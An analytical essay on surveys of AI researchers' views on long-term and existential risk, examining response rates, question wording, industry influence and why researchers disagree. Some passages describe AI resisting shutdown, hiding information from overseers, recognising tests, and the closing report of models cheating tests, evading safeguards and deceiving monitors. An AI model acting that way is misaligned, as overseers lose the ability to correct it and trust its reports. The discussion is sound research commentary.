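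In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They may have thought that AGI needs new methods, so their answer doesn't show that they considered it impossible or even distant. About half of UCL's respondents had agreed that AGI is inevitable, and a person can consistently hold both opinions. The AAAI survey is at least a year and a half old, and AI has since solved mathematical problems that researchers expected to take decades, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

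AAAI let respondents choose which themes to answer questions about. For example, 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. The AGI results may therefore also come from only some of the 475 respondents. Of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety, 67.5% said the subject was relevant or very relevant to their own research, a far larger share than in any count of papers. People who care about a theme are more likely to choose it, and someone can find safety relevant without writing a paper about it.

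The UCL team asked how governments should change their funding for different areas of AI research. Respondents clearly preferred healthcare and education, and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. Most also wanted developers to make advanced models open-source, which roughly means that anyone may use and modify them, though the survey didn't define the term. Four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

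Most of the UCL respondents objected to the technology industry's influence over research priorities. Three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so this objection came largely from people outside the industry. However, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) also reports that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which means after the research rather than while people are deciding what to study.

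### Company money and staff

The movement of money and people into industry gives the complaint a basis. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. They could offer higher salaries and had the computers and data that large models require.

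Counts of papers barely reflect this. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced only 11.5% of the AI publications from 2024 whose authors had a known affiliation, while universities produced 68.1%. In the United States, the companies' share was about a quarter. Models give almost the opposite picture:

| Who produced it | AI publications, 2024 | Notable AI models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 11.5% | 91.6% |
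| Academia | 68.1% | 1.1% |
| Industry and academia together | no separate figure | 5.3% |

The models come from a list by the research group Epoch AI, which selects them for reasons such as advancing the state of the art, historical importance or a large number of citations. Of the 95 models from 2025, companies made 87 (91.6%) and universities made one. That percentage overstates companies' share of AI research as a whole, because the list would rarely include work such as a new way to detect pedestrians. But the list is much better than a count of papers for seeing who builds the systems that people have in mind when they discuss long-term risk.

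A count of papers gives a doctoral student's article the same weight as a technical report by hundreds of company employees with an enormous computing budget. Companies also disclose less than they used to. In 2025, developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of the most expensive models or how much data went into them.

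The share of AI research aimed at general intelligence depends on whether it is measured by papers or by computing power. Most AI researchers do limited technical work, and AGI may be a minority interest by number of papers, but it is the declared goal of some of the world's largest research programmes by computing power. OpenAI and Google, whose DeepMind division leads its AI research, both openly want to build AGI, and together they produced 31 of the 95 notable models.

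### Research topics and beliefs about risk

Beliefs about risk are only one influence on what researchers choose to study. Conitzer says his colleagues do technical work because it lets them make progress and win respect, whether or not they think the philosophical questions matter.

Even if worried researchers tend to avoid driver assistance, a person's topic is weak evidence of whether they worry about long-term risk. As an invented example, suppose 4,000 of 10,000 researchers are worried, and that 2% of the worried and 3% of the unworried work on driver assistance. The area would then have 80 worried and 180 unworried researchers. Although unworried people are one and a half times as likely to choose it, 31% of those who work there would be worried, compared with 40% of the whole field. A topic would be a good guide to someone's opinion only if the two groups chose it at very different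 rates.

The same technical problem can matter for near and distant dangers. Baum gives the example of side effects, the harm a machine does while pursuing some other goal. A military drone sent to attack terrorists could kill civilians, and a superintelligent stock trader could physically attack people. A researcher could work on the drone problem because of the stock trader problem, or without having heard of it.

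People can also write safety papers without fearing a catastrophe. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* checked the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available and confirmed links to the safety organisations or funders on its list for only 150. The search probably missed some links, but most of the growth in safety research still seems to come from people outside these organisations. Some of them may share the organisations' fears, while others have found an interesting problem in a growing area.

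## Whether the surveys measure what the field believes

A researcher's topic is weak evidence of their fears, so finding out what the field believes requires the surveys. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, and the UCL team have criticised each other's methods, and both make some valid criticisms. Most of the researchers they invited never answered, and the two groups asked very different questions.

### Response rates of 4%, 7.6% and 15%

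In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives response rates of 15% for ESPAI and 4% for the UCL survey, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6% for their own survey. These rates count people at different stages. The ESPAI numbers below come from Grace and colleagues, who left out 1,607 email addresses that did not work.

| Stage | ESPAI, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
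| Answered at least one question | 2,778 (15.0%) | no separate figure |
| Finished | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The UCL team used RR6, the most generous of AAPOR's six response-rate formulas, which treats people who answer only part of a questionnaire as respondents. For the analysis, however, the team kept only people who had finished the questionnaire and ticked "yes" on a consent form, which removed another 1,058. Grace's 4% includes only the people who remained.

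But ESPAI's 15% includes everyone who answered even one question, so Grace compared a lenient count for ESPAI with a strict one for UCL. When both surveys are counted the same way, researchers were still a little over twice as likely to open ESPAI as to start the UCL survey, and almost three times as likely to finish it. ESPAI respondents got at least four reminders and $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes, while UCL respondents got two reminders and no money.

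Neither rate is unusual for a survey sent to so many people. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys from 2003. The median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

The latest ESPAI round probably had a much lower response rate than the 2023 round. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 results, and Grace says in the FAQ that the team wrote to tens of thousands of people that year. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 8% responded. Part of the apparent rise in the median risk estimate from 5% to 10% could therefore be due to a different mix of respondents.

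### The worst case

Someone who knows nothing about the people who stayed away can still work out the limits of what the whole group might think:

lowest possible share = response rate × share among respondents

highest possible share = lowest possible share + (1 − response rate)

Suppose 15% of the researchers invited to ESPAI responded, and half of those put the risk at 5% or more. That half is 7.5% of everyone invited. The true share among all invitees could then be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the nonrespondents would have given such a high estimate, to 92.5%, if all of them would have.

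The limits for the UCL survey are even wider. Of the 99,516 people invited, 3,718 answered the question about their main worry, and about 126 of them named existential risk. The share of everyone invited who would name it could therefore be anywhere from 0.1% to 96.4%.

The arithmetic shows that we can't infer what the field believes from the respondents' answers without some evidence about the people who didn't answer, even though nobody thinks the truth lies at either end of these ranges.

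It also shows that we can say much more safely that a large minority of researchers see a serious risk than that a majority do. In 2023, 57.8% of ESPAI's respondents gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the share among everyone invited was under half, so a fairly small difference between the two groups would make "most researchers" wrong. Even if the difference were enormous and only 20% of non-respondents would have given such an estimate, the overall share would still be about 26%.

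People who choose to take part in a survey can be very unlike researchers in general. As an extreme example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of ESPAI's main extinction question.

Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. Self-selection can't explain all of this gap, because the audience answered more than two years later, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and saw slightly different wording.

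### Evidence about the people who did not answer

Grace's first evidence that ESPAI has no such problem is that few people dropped out. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace notes in the FAQ that the medians would still be 5% even if the least worried 5% had left early and the least worried 5% of those who remained had skipped the second question on extinction. In 2022, only 73% finished, but the median on the main extinction question was the same.

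People who never opened the survey are a bigger problem. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most of them probably didn't know that the survey covered extinction, though they could have guessed from the organisers' names and the links to earlier rounds in the emails. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under several affiliations, including the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. The affiliation made no clear difference to response rates, though Grace says this was not a careful experiment.

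Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women, people in industry and people with at least 1,000 citations were each underrepresented among respondents by roughly a third, and people in Asia by less. Scientific American reported that Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that junior people were more likely to answer. The citation figures support this suspicion. But the most cited respondents were about as worried as the rest, and academics and industry researchers gave the same median answer on extinction, so correcting these imbalances would hardly change the result.

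Mitchell also complains that the mailing list left out the main conferences on AI ethics. A higher response rate would not bring in authors from those conferences, who might well have different priorities.

The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. They are unlikely to have taken part to warn people about AI, but their median estimate of the extinction risk was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest.

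In the preprint by Grace and colleagues, one table shows that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. Another table gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome. If 71% of a group answer more than 10%, its median can't be 5%, so at least one of the tables must contain a mistake, and the comparison between the groups is best ignored.

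### What this evidence cannot exclude

Leaving out the enthusiasts shows that they did not produce the 5% median, but it does not correct for sceptics who didn't respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read ESPAI's questions and declined to take part. Researchers like him, who know the debate and reject its premises, would be missing from both the full sample and the group who had thought little about the subject. Comparing citations or employers can't reveal their absence either, because researchers with identical careers may disagree completely about AI.

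Grace thinks that few people refuse for reasons like this. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only twelve used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected from such research, such as drawing attention away from current problems. Grace treats 10% of non-respondents as a rough upper guess for people who refuse because of their opinions. If that is right, all of these people put the risk below 5%, and everyone else resembles the respondents, then about 53% of the researchers invited would still put it at 5% or more. But twelve volunteers are far too few to establish the 10% figure.

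In 2019, Baobao Zhang's team found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, compared with ESPAI's 5%. About 20% of the people the team invited took part, a higher rate than ESPAI's in 2023. The difference between the medians may be partly due to chance or timing, but it is a reason not to treat 5% as a precise measurement.

Grace suggests testing for this bias by paying some people much more than $50 to take the survey. If the extra money brought in many researchers who would otherwise have refused, and they were less worried, the size of the bias would be easier to estimate.

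There is less evidence of this kind for the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in their questions probably don't represent the field perfectly. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation says the survey's purpose is to understand researchers' values, visions for the future and opinions on the role of the public. That description might attract people who already care about AI's effects on society and are therefore likely to name a social harm. About 30% of the people who started the survey didn't finish it, compared with about 19% of those who opened ESPAI.

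The figure for existential risk would probably have been low even if the sample had contained no AGI sceptics. Among people who thought AGI inevitable, 5% expressed worries about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think so.

Selection can also happen when people choose their careers, long before a survey is sent. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. People who doubt that AI will get very far have less reason to work on it. This biases the surveys as predictions of the future, but not as descriptions of what AI researchers believe.

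### Dietterich's objection to the questions

Dietterich said he declined because many of the questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Some required respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build machines that could outperform people at every task, which not every researcher takes for granted. He told Scientific American that almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted careful analysis of each risk instead, and doubted that most respondents were doing such analysis.

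Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part. He objected that the questions did not explain how AI would cause extinction, what the imagined systems could do, or when they would exist.

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. According to the FAQ, half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

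Dietterich is right that assuming such machines will exist can raise an estimate. A researcher who gives them a 40% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they do, would answer 10% with the assumption and 4% without it. But the assumption can't explain ESPAI's main result, because only the question about long-run effects included it. The direct question about extinction did not, and its mean answer was higher, at 16.2% compared with 9%.

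His point about careful analysis is harder to answer. The survey took a median of 16 minutes and included many other difficult questions, so most respondents can't have spent long on the extinction questions. The answers are evidence of researchers' quick impressions. Those impressions may be what the field believes in the ordinary sense of the word, but few of the answers can be the result of a risk assessment.

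O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking experts for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. A headline with a single number does hide this, but the full results don't. The middle half of the answers to the main extinction question spanned 19 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below 0%, at least a quarter of respondents must have put the risk at 19% or more, while half put it at 5% or less.

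### Extinction or disempowerment

Grace explains that AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment together in the direct questions to include futures that would in effect end humanity even if some people survived, for example because machines had permanently taken over all important decisions.

The answers don't show how respondents divided their estimates between extinction and survival without power. Suppose one researcher gives extinction a 4% chance and survival without power a 1% chance, while another gives them 0.1% and 4.9%. Both would answer 5%. According to Scientific American, the headlines in January 2024 were about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That figure is close to the first researcher's estimate for extinction but fifty times the second's.

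Grace accepts that this simplification can mislead, and suspects that literal extinction makes up a small part of the total. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. The specialists in FRI's 2022 tournament, who estimated only the chance of extinction, gave somewhat lower figures. Grace and colleagues report that the tournament's AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for AI causing extinction by 2100, though the group was small and the estimate covered only the years up to that date.

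The combined wording also makes ESPAI harder to compare with the UCL survey. Someone who mainly feared that people would gradually lose control over their lives could count towards ESPAI's 5%, but the UCL coders might have put the same fear under "disempowerment" or "alignment and control" instead of "existential risk".

### "1 in X"

A more radical doubt is whether people mean anything definite by 5%. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament, also asked college graduates from the general public about existential risks. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

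If AI researchers reacted in the same way, ESPAI's median would be almost meaningless. Grace gives several reasons for doubting that they would:

- A person who believes in a risk of 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if these were also clumsy ways of expressing a minute chance.
- As far as Grace knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and its size is surprising.
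- People who have thought a lot about AI's effects have probably come across other examples of unlikely events, yet their estimates are similar to other people's or somewhat higher.

The point about high answers is the most convincing, because trouble with tiny numbers can't fully explain why a quarter of respondents choose 19% or more. Grace's argument about whole numbers is weaker, because people may use 5% to mean "unlikely, but not impossible" without calculating anything. The comparison with people who have thought more about the risk is also weak, since they may have thought about it because they were worried.

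Even if researchers showed the same effect, the lower numbers would not necessarily be better. Karger and colleagues changed both the form of the answer and the examples that came before it, so the examples may have caused much of the fall. Someone who has just read about a 1-in-300,000 chance may take it as a hint about what size of answer is sensible. AI Impacts already gives random groups of respondents different versions of its questions, so it could easily test a "1 in X" version on researchers.

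### How 5% and 3% can both be right

The two famous results would be compatible even if the same people had produced both. Imagine 100 researchers who each estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and then name their main worry:

| Estimate of the risk | Researchers | Name extinction | Name something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 5% | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| 10% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
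| 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| All | 100 | 3 | 97 |

When the estimates are sorted from lowest to highest, the 50th and 51st are both 5%, so the median is 5%. Yet only three people name extinction, because the others worry more about harms that are more likely or more immediate.

Suppose that the 97 others all put the risk at 0.01%. The UCL question would still produce a figure of 3%, but the median estimate would fall from 5% to 0.01%. The UCL result would therefore be the same whether the field saw a serious risk or almost none. ESPAI's probability question, on the other hand, doesn't show how many researchers have extinction as their main worry. The median would stay at 5% whether none of the 100 researchers named it or all of them did.

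For this reason, the title of Karanam's article on the UCL survey goes too far. It asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers, "Our survey suggests not". The survey showed that few researchers put that threat first. Few also put misinformation first. Only 8.8% of UCL's respondents named it as their main worry, although 86% of respondents in ESPAI said it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

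The 3% is therefore easy to reconcile with the median, but not with the highest estimates. In the invented group, seven people see a 30% chance of catastrophe and still name something else, which is odd. The real results are odd in a similar way. At least a quarter of ESPAI's respondents put the risk at 19% or more, while at most 12% of UCL's named any long-term worry, including loss of control and superintelligence. If the two groups of respondents held similar opinions, more than half of the people who gave those high estimates would have named some other worry.

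Some respondents may have been thinking of a very distant future, but a quarter of those whom AI Impacts asked only about the next 100 years still gave a probability of about 20% or more. Worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer ESPAI, or people may write down a high number without feeling much fear. To find out, a survey team would have to ask the same researchers for both a probability and their main worry, and reverse the order of the questions for half of them.

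## Why researchers disagree about long-term risk

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun believes it is effectively zero. Field cites both opinions to introduce a survey on the reasons for such disagreements. Both men are experienced researchers, so a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. Part of the explanation seems to be that worried and unworried researchers imagine very different machines.

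### Tools and agents

Field emailed 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Of the 111 people who responded (about 10%), two thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

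Field used the language model Claude to extract objections to worrying about AI from transcripts of 42 interviews that Vael Gates had held with AI researchers. Field then turned the nine most common objections into statements that people could accept or reject.

Respondents who thought catastrophic risks were overstated were also more likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. On the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

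The two views differ most clearly on whether we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. On the five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 1.29 for the statement that we can, compared with 2.93 for academics. An AI that is only a tool would not resist being turned off. But a system that pursues a goal will usually fail to reach it once it is off, so staying on is useful whatever the goal is. Systems with very different final goals would therefore pursue some of the same intermediate ones, a tendency safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Researchers who expect AI systems to be only tools have little reason to accept this argument.

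The survey shows which opinions go together, and the links are modest. It doesn't show that experts divide neatly into two camps, although Field's statement that they "cluster into two viewpoints" makes it sound that way. For example, the correlation between thinking AGI is too far away to worry about and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.33, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Either answer therefore accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other (0.33 squared).

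At least 19% of respondents held opinions from both sides, since 77% (78% in the abstract) thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. These respondents may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as an attack with an AI-designed virus.

Respondents also disagreed about whether existing approaches to machine learning can produce AGI. Only 27% thought they can. Safety researchers gave this claim an average rating of 3.57, and academics gave it 2.40. Respondents who agreed with it were less likely to dismiss AGI as too distant to matter.

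### Whether knowledge makes people worry

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 33% for the alignment problem. The abstract wrongly reports that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, when 21% was the share who knew it at least fairly well.

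According to Field, the least concerned respondents knew the least about these ideas, so some of them may be sceptical because they haven't met the arguments. These are the correlations between knowing an idea and agreeing with five of the statements:

| Statement | Alignment problem | Scalable oversight | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
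| Catastrophic risks are overstated | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.23 |
| We can always turn off our AIs | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Researchers should be concerned | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Field concludes that the relationship is strong, but even the largest of these correlations accounts for only 9% of the variation. The correlation in the bottom row is close to zero, so people who knew the ideas were hardly more likely than others to say that researchers should be concerned.

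A few safety researchers could have produced much of the pattern. Field's sample included ten, but probably only seven rated the statements, because the group's averages on all nine match fractions with a denominator of seven. In a hypothetical sample of 80 people, suppose seven are safety researchers who score, on average, two points higher than the others for knowing an idea and 1.7 points lower for thinking the risks overstated. If knowledge and opinion are unrelated within each group, and both have a standard deviation of one point, the correlation across all 80 people is still about −0.2, almost as large as the −0.23 in the table.

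Even a strong correlation would not show that knowledge causes concern. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and some make it their career. Field tested whether knowledge causes concern by having each respondent read one of four texts and then rate the statements again. Three were warnings: Stuart Russell on AI with the wrong goals, Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. The fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance.

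This result is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge causes concern, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and a five-minute excerpt can't teach much about a subject. Longer discussion may have more effect. When Gates contacted interviewees again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. But there was no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much they would have changed their minds without the interview.

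### Shared assumptions among safety researchers

Knowledge and concern could also go together because people pick up both from the same community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its central ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. The community grows through web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

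Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who wants to act ethically. The student joins a society, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows forum debates about AI and humanity's future. Influenced by these discussions, the student takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Such a person could learn the term "instrumental convergence" and come to fear AI without either causing the other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, worried researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but may also have lost some of its strengths.

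How people came to hold a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Physicists also learn from one another, and sceptics about AI have their own colleagues and habits of thought. It is more useful to ask whether the arguments persuade people outside the community, and in the Gates interviews they often seemed to. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 researchers called the argument about alignment valid, and 30 of these had not heard of AI alignment before. But Gates had just explained the argument to them, and some may have agreed out of politeness.

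Some people in the field are wary of copying one another's opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews, asked specialists to answer from their own understanding of the world and not to defer to others.

Specialists are more worried than the field as a whole. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in existential risk work, surveyed people about to attend. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That median is five times ESPAI's 2023 median for AI researchers.

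The summit's estimates cover nuclear war and other dangers as well as AI, because its question did not name AI as the cause. ESPAI's main question covered only AI but had no deadline. The choice of participants probably matters more than either difference. Few researchers who consider the risk negligible would spend their careers on it or be invited. One critic complained that the organisers chose people partly for sharing a particular set of ideas, and that the survey amplified already prominent voices.

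Even within this selected group, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between expected date and estimated risk was weak (−0.25). Several distinguished disempowerment from extinction, and one put the chance of extinction below 10%.

When asked how the community working on existential risk should change its spending, 73% of these respondents wanted it to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing AI systems from taking over by themselves. This brings them somewhat closer to the UCL respondents, who worried most about what people would do with AI.

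### The reasons researchers give

In the 2016 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts asked researchers how far concerns about AI came from misunderstandings of the research. Of the 118 who answered, 74 described the misunderstandings. Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, combined the most common answers into one view. In this view, AI looked impressive in a few examples, but these made up a large fraction of what it could do, and it often failed when they were varied slightly. Nobody knew how to make AI general, and even building one that could live successfully as a rat seemed a wildly ambitious goal.

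Grace accepted that researchers probably knew better than she did how far away general AI was, but she suspected they had misjudged the people they disagreed with. Many researchers took it for granted that nobody should worry about a danger decades in advance, so they assumed anyone who was worried must expect it soon.

The computer scientist Michael Littman of Brown University gave a fuller version of the sceptical view in an older conversation with the blogger Jeff Kaufman. Kaufman writes in *Conversation with Michael Littman* that Littman thought people would probably build machines as intelligent as humans eventually, but only after many more breakthroughs. Working with deep learning had made Littman less impressed by it. When he tried to reproduce published results, he often found that they depended on getting many settings just right.

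Littman also objected to the methods of people who worked on long-term risk. He thought their deductions were consistent with one another but untested against the world, so nobody could tell whether the work was making progress. In a later email he criticised the assumption that more computing power would produce much more intelligence. He argued that physicists can extrapolate to distant galaxies because they understand energy and gravity well, but that intelligence is not a physical quantity of that kind.

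Recent progress has weakened some of these reasons. It is hard to say that AI systems that prove famous mathematical conjectures can handle only a few well-specified examples, and much of the improvement came from developing existing methods. But Littman's doubts went beyond timing. When Kaufman asked him what he would work on if AGI needed only a lot more engineering, Littman found that scenario hard to imagine and was unsure of his answer, but he thought losing control of AI would probably still not be among the most urgent problems. A researcher who agrees with him could expect AGI soon and remain fairly calm.

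He was also already working on better ways to specify what people want from a machine, a problem many safety researchers consider central to their field. He valued the work because it would be useful now.

The Gates interviews, from February and March 2022, show how common such reasons were. Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the others through recommendations. Three quarters said at some point that AGI would happen. Gates then put two arguments to them, using the example of an AI that runs a company:

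- Alignment: its designers tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people, but can't translate everything they care about into mathematics, so it does something they didn't intend.
- Instrumental incentives: it notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it leaves worrying information out of its reports to them.

At some point, 55 interviewees, more than half, accepted the alignment argument, and the same number accepted the argument about incentives. Those who rejected the alignment argument often expected developers to solve the problem in their normal work or catch mistakes in testing. Some pointed out that people have conflicting aims too, and that AI doesn't need to be perfectly aligned. Those who rejected the argument about incentives most often said that nobody would design a system's objective that way, or that people or other AI systems would monitor the system.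 Seventeen interviewees considered misuse a bigger problem than badly aligned AGI.

These objections are mostly about whether ordinary engineering will be good enough. A researcher who expects faults to show up while they are still small and easy to correct can accept that AI may misbehave without expecting a catastrophe. The argument about incentives is worrying because it describes a fault that the system would hide, and passing a test is much less reassuring if the system can recognise the test.

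Opinions also varied by research area. Among 19 people in computer vision, 57% did not accept the alignment argument, compared with 30% of 19 people in reinforcement learning. This may be because people in reinforcement learning train systems to pursue rewards and often see them earn rewards in ways nobody wanted, while a program that draws boxes around pedestrians looks much more like a tool. The groups are too small to put much weight on the difference, and one person sorted most of the answers without a systematic check.

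People who accepted the argument were not noticeably more interested in working on the problem. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, about a third were interested in alignment research or already doing it, and the share was similar whether or not they had called the argument valid. This comparison may be misleading, because Gates tended not to ask about interest in alignment research when people had rejected the arguments. Many of those who weren't interested had other research priorities or thought they were a poor fit.

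### Politics, belief in AGI and employers

In *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) looked outside AI research for causes of disagreement. Bao surveyed researchers at American institutions who had published AI-related papers between 2010 and 2020. The survey received 2,352 responses in March and April 2022, a response rate of 8%.

Respondents rated how likely AI was to have various good effects, such as better health and a stronger economy, and various bad ones. Bao then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. A later journal article by Bao and colleagues used data from the same survey but got different sizes for most of the groups, as O'Donovan and colleagues report:

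| Group | Risks | Benefits | Dissertation, 2022 | Article, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 41% | 40.9% |
| Supportive | Low | High | 23% | 20.6% |
| Sceptical | High | Low | 21% | 9.5% |
| Ambiguous | Middling | Middling | 9% | 28.8% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 6% | 0.2% |

The sceptical group shrank by more than half and the ambiguous one tripled, so the borders between groups depend heavily on the analysis. The ambivalent group, which sees both high risks and high benefits, was the largest both times and hardly changed, so its view is a common opinion in its own right among AI scientists.

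The analysis covered four risks: greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty, and job losses. The 41% figure therefore doesn't mean that 41% feared extinction.

Even among experts, judgements of these risks were related to politics. Socially and economically conservative scientists saw smaller risks and larger benefits. Scientists who paid more attention to political news saw larger risks, as did those less inclined to believe that scientists know best what is good for the public. Older respondents saw slightly smaller risks. But all the factors Bao measured together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in perceived risk. Politics may matter even less to judgements of extinction risk, because people have long argued politically about inequality and personal liberty but not about how superintelligent machines would behave.

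O'Donovan and colleagues compared the main worries of different groups in the UCL survey:

| Main worry | Group | Share | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | Think AGI inevitable | 5% | Do not | 1% |
| Hype | Think AGI inevitable | 2% | Do not | 10% |
| Privacy | Think AGI inevitable | 5% | Do not | 2% |
| Bias | Women | 8% | Men | 4% |
| Hype | Work in companies | 7% | Other researchers | 4% |
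| Effect on jobs | Work in companies | 9% | Other researchers | 7% |

Respondents' views on hype and existential risk differ more sharply by whether they believe in AGI than by gender or employer. If AGI isn't coming, talk of extinction is itself a form of hype, whereas worrying about control makes more sense if it is. But 95% of the believers named a worry other than AGI, and believers were much more likely than other respondents to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

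Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also the group most concerned about hype, which their employers are often accused of producing. This may be because people notice exaggeration more easily when it is about their own work.

### The people closest to the technology

The UCL team suggests that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. The idea comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who wrote about a "certainty trough" in 1998. In his account, uncertainty is lowest among people who promote or rely on the technology without doing the research, and rises again among outsiders who distrust the whole project.

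O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment". But they didn't ask respondents how sure they were of their opinions, and they surveyed few people who could count as one step removed.

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says Axios relied on more than two dozen sources. One of their two main concerns was that reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, which can teach them to cheat on the tests and get around safeguards. The other was that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, and the most advanced ones reportedly gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

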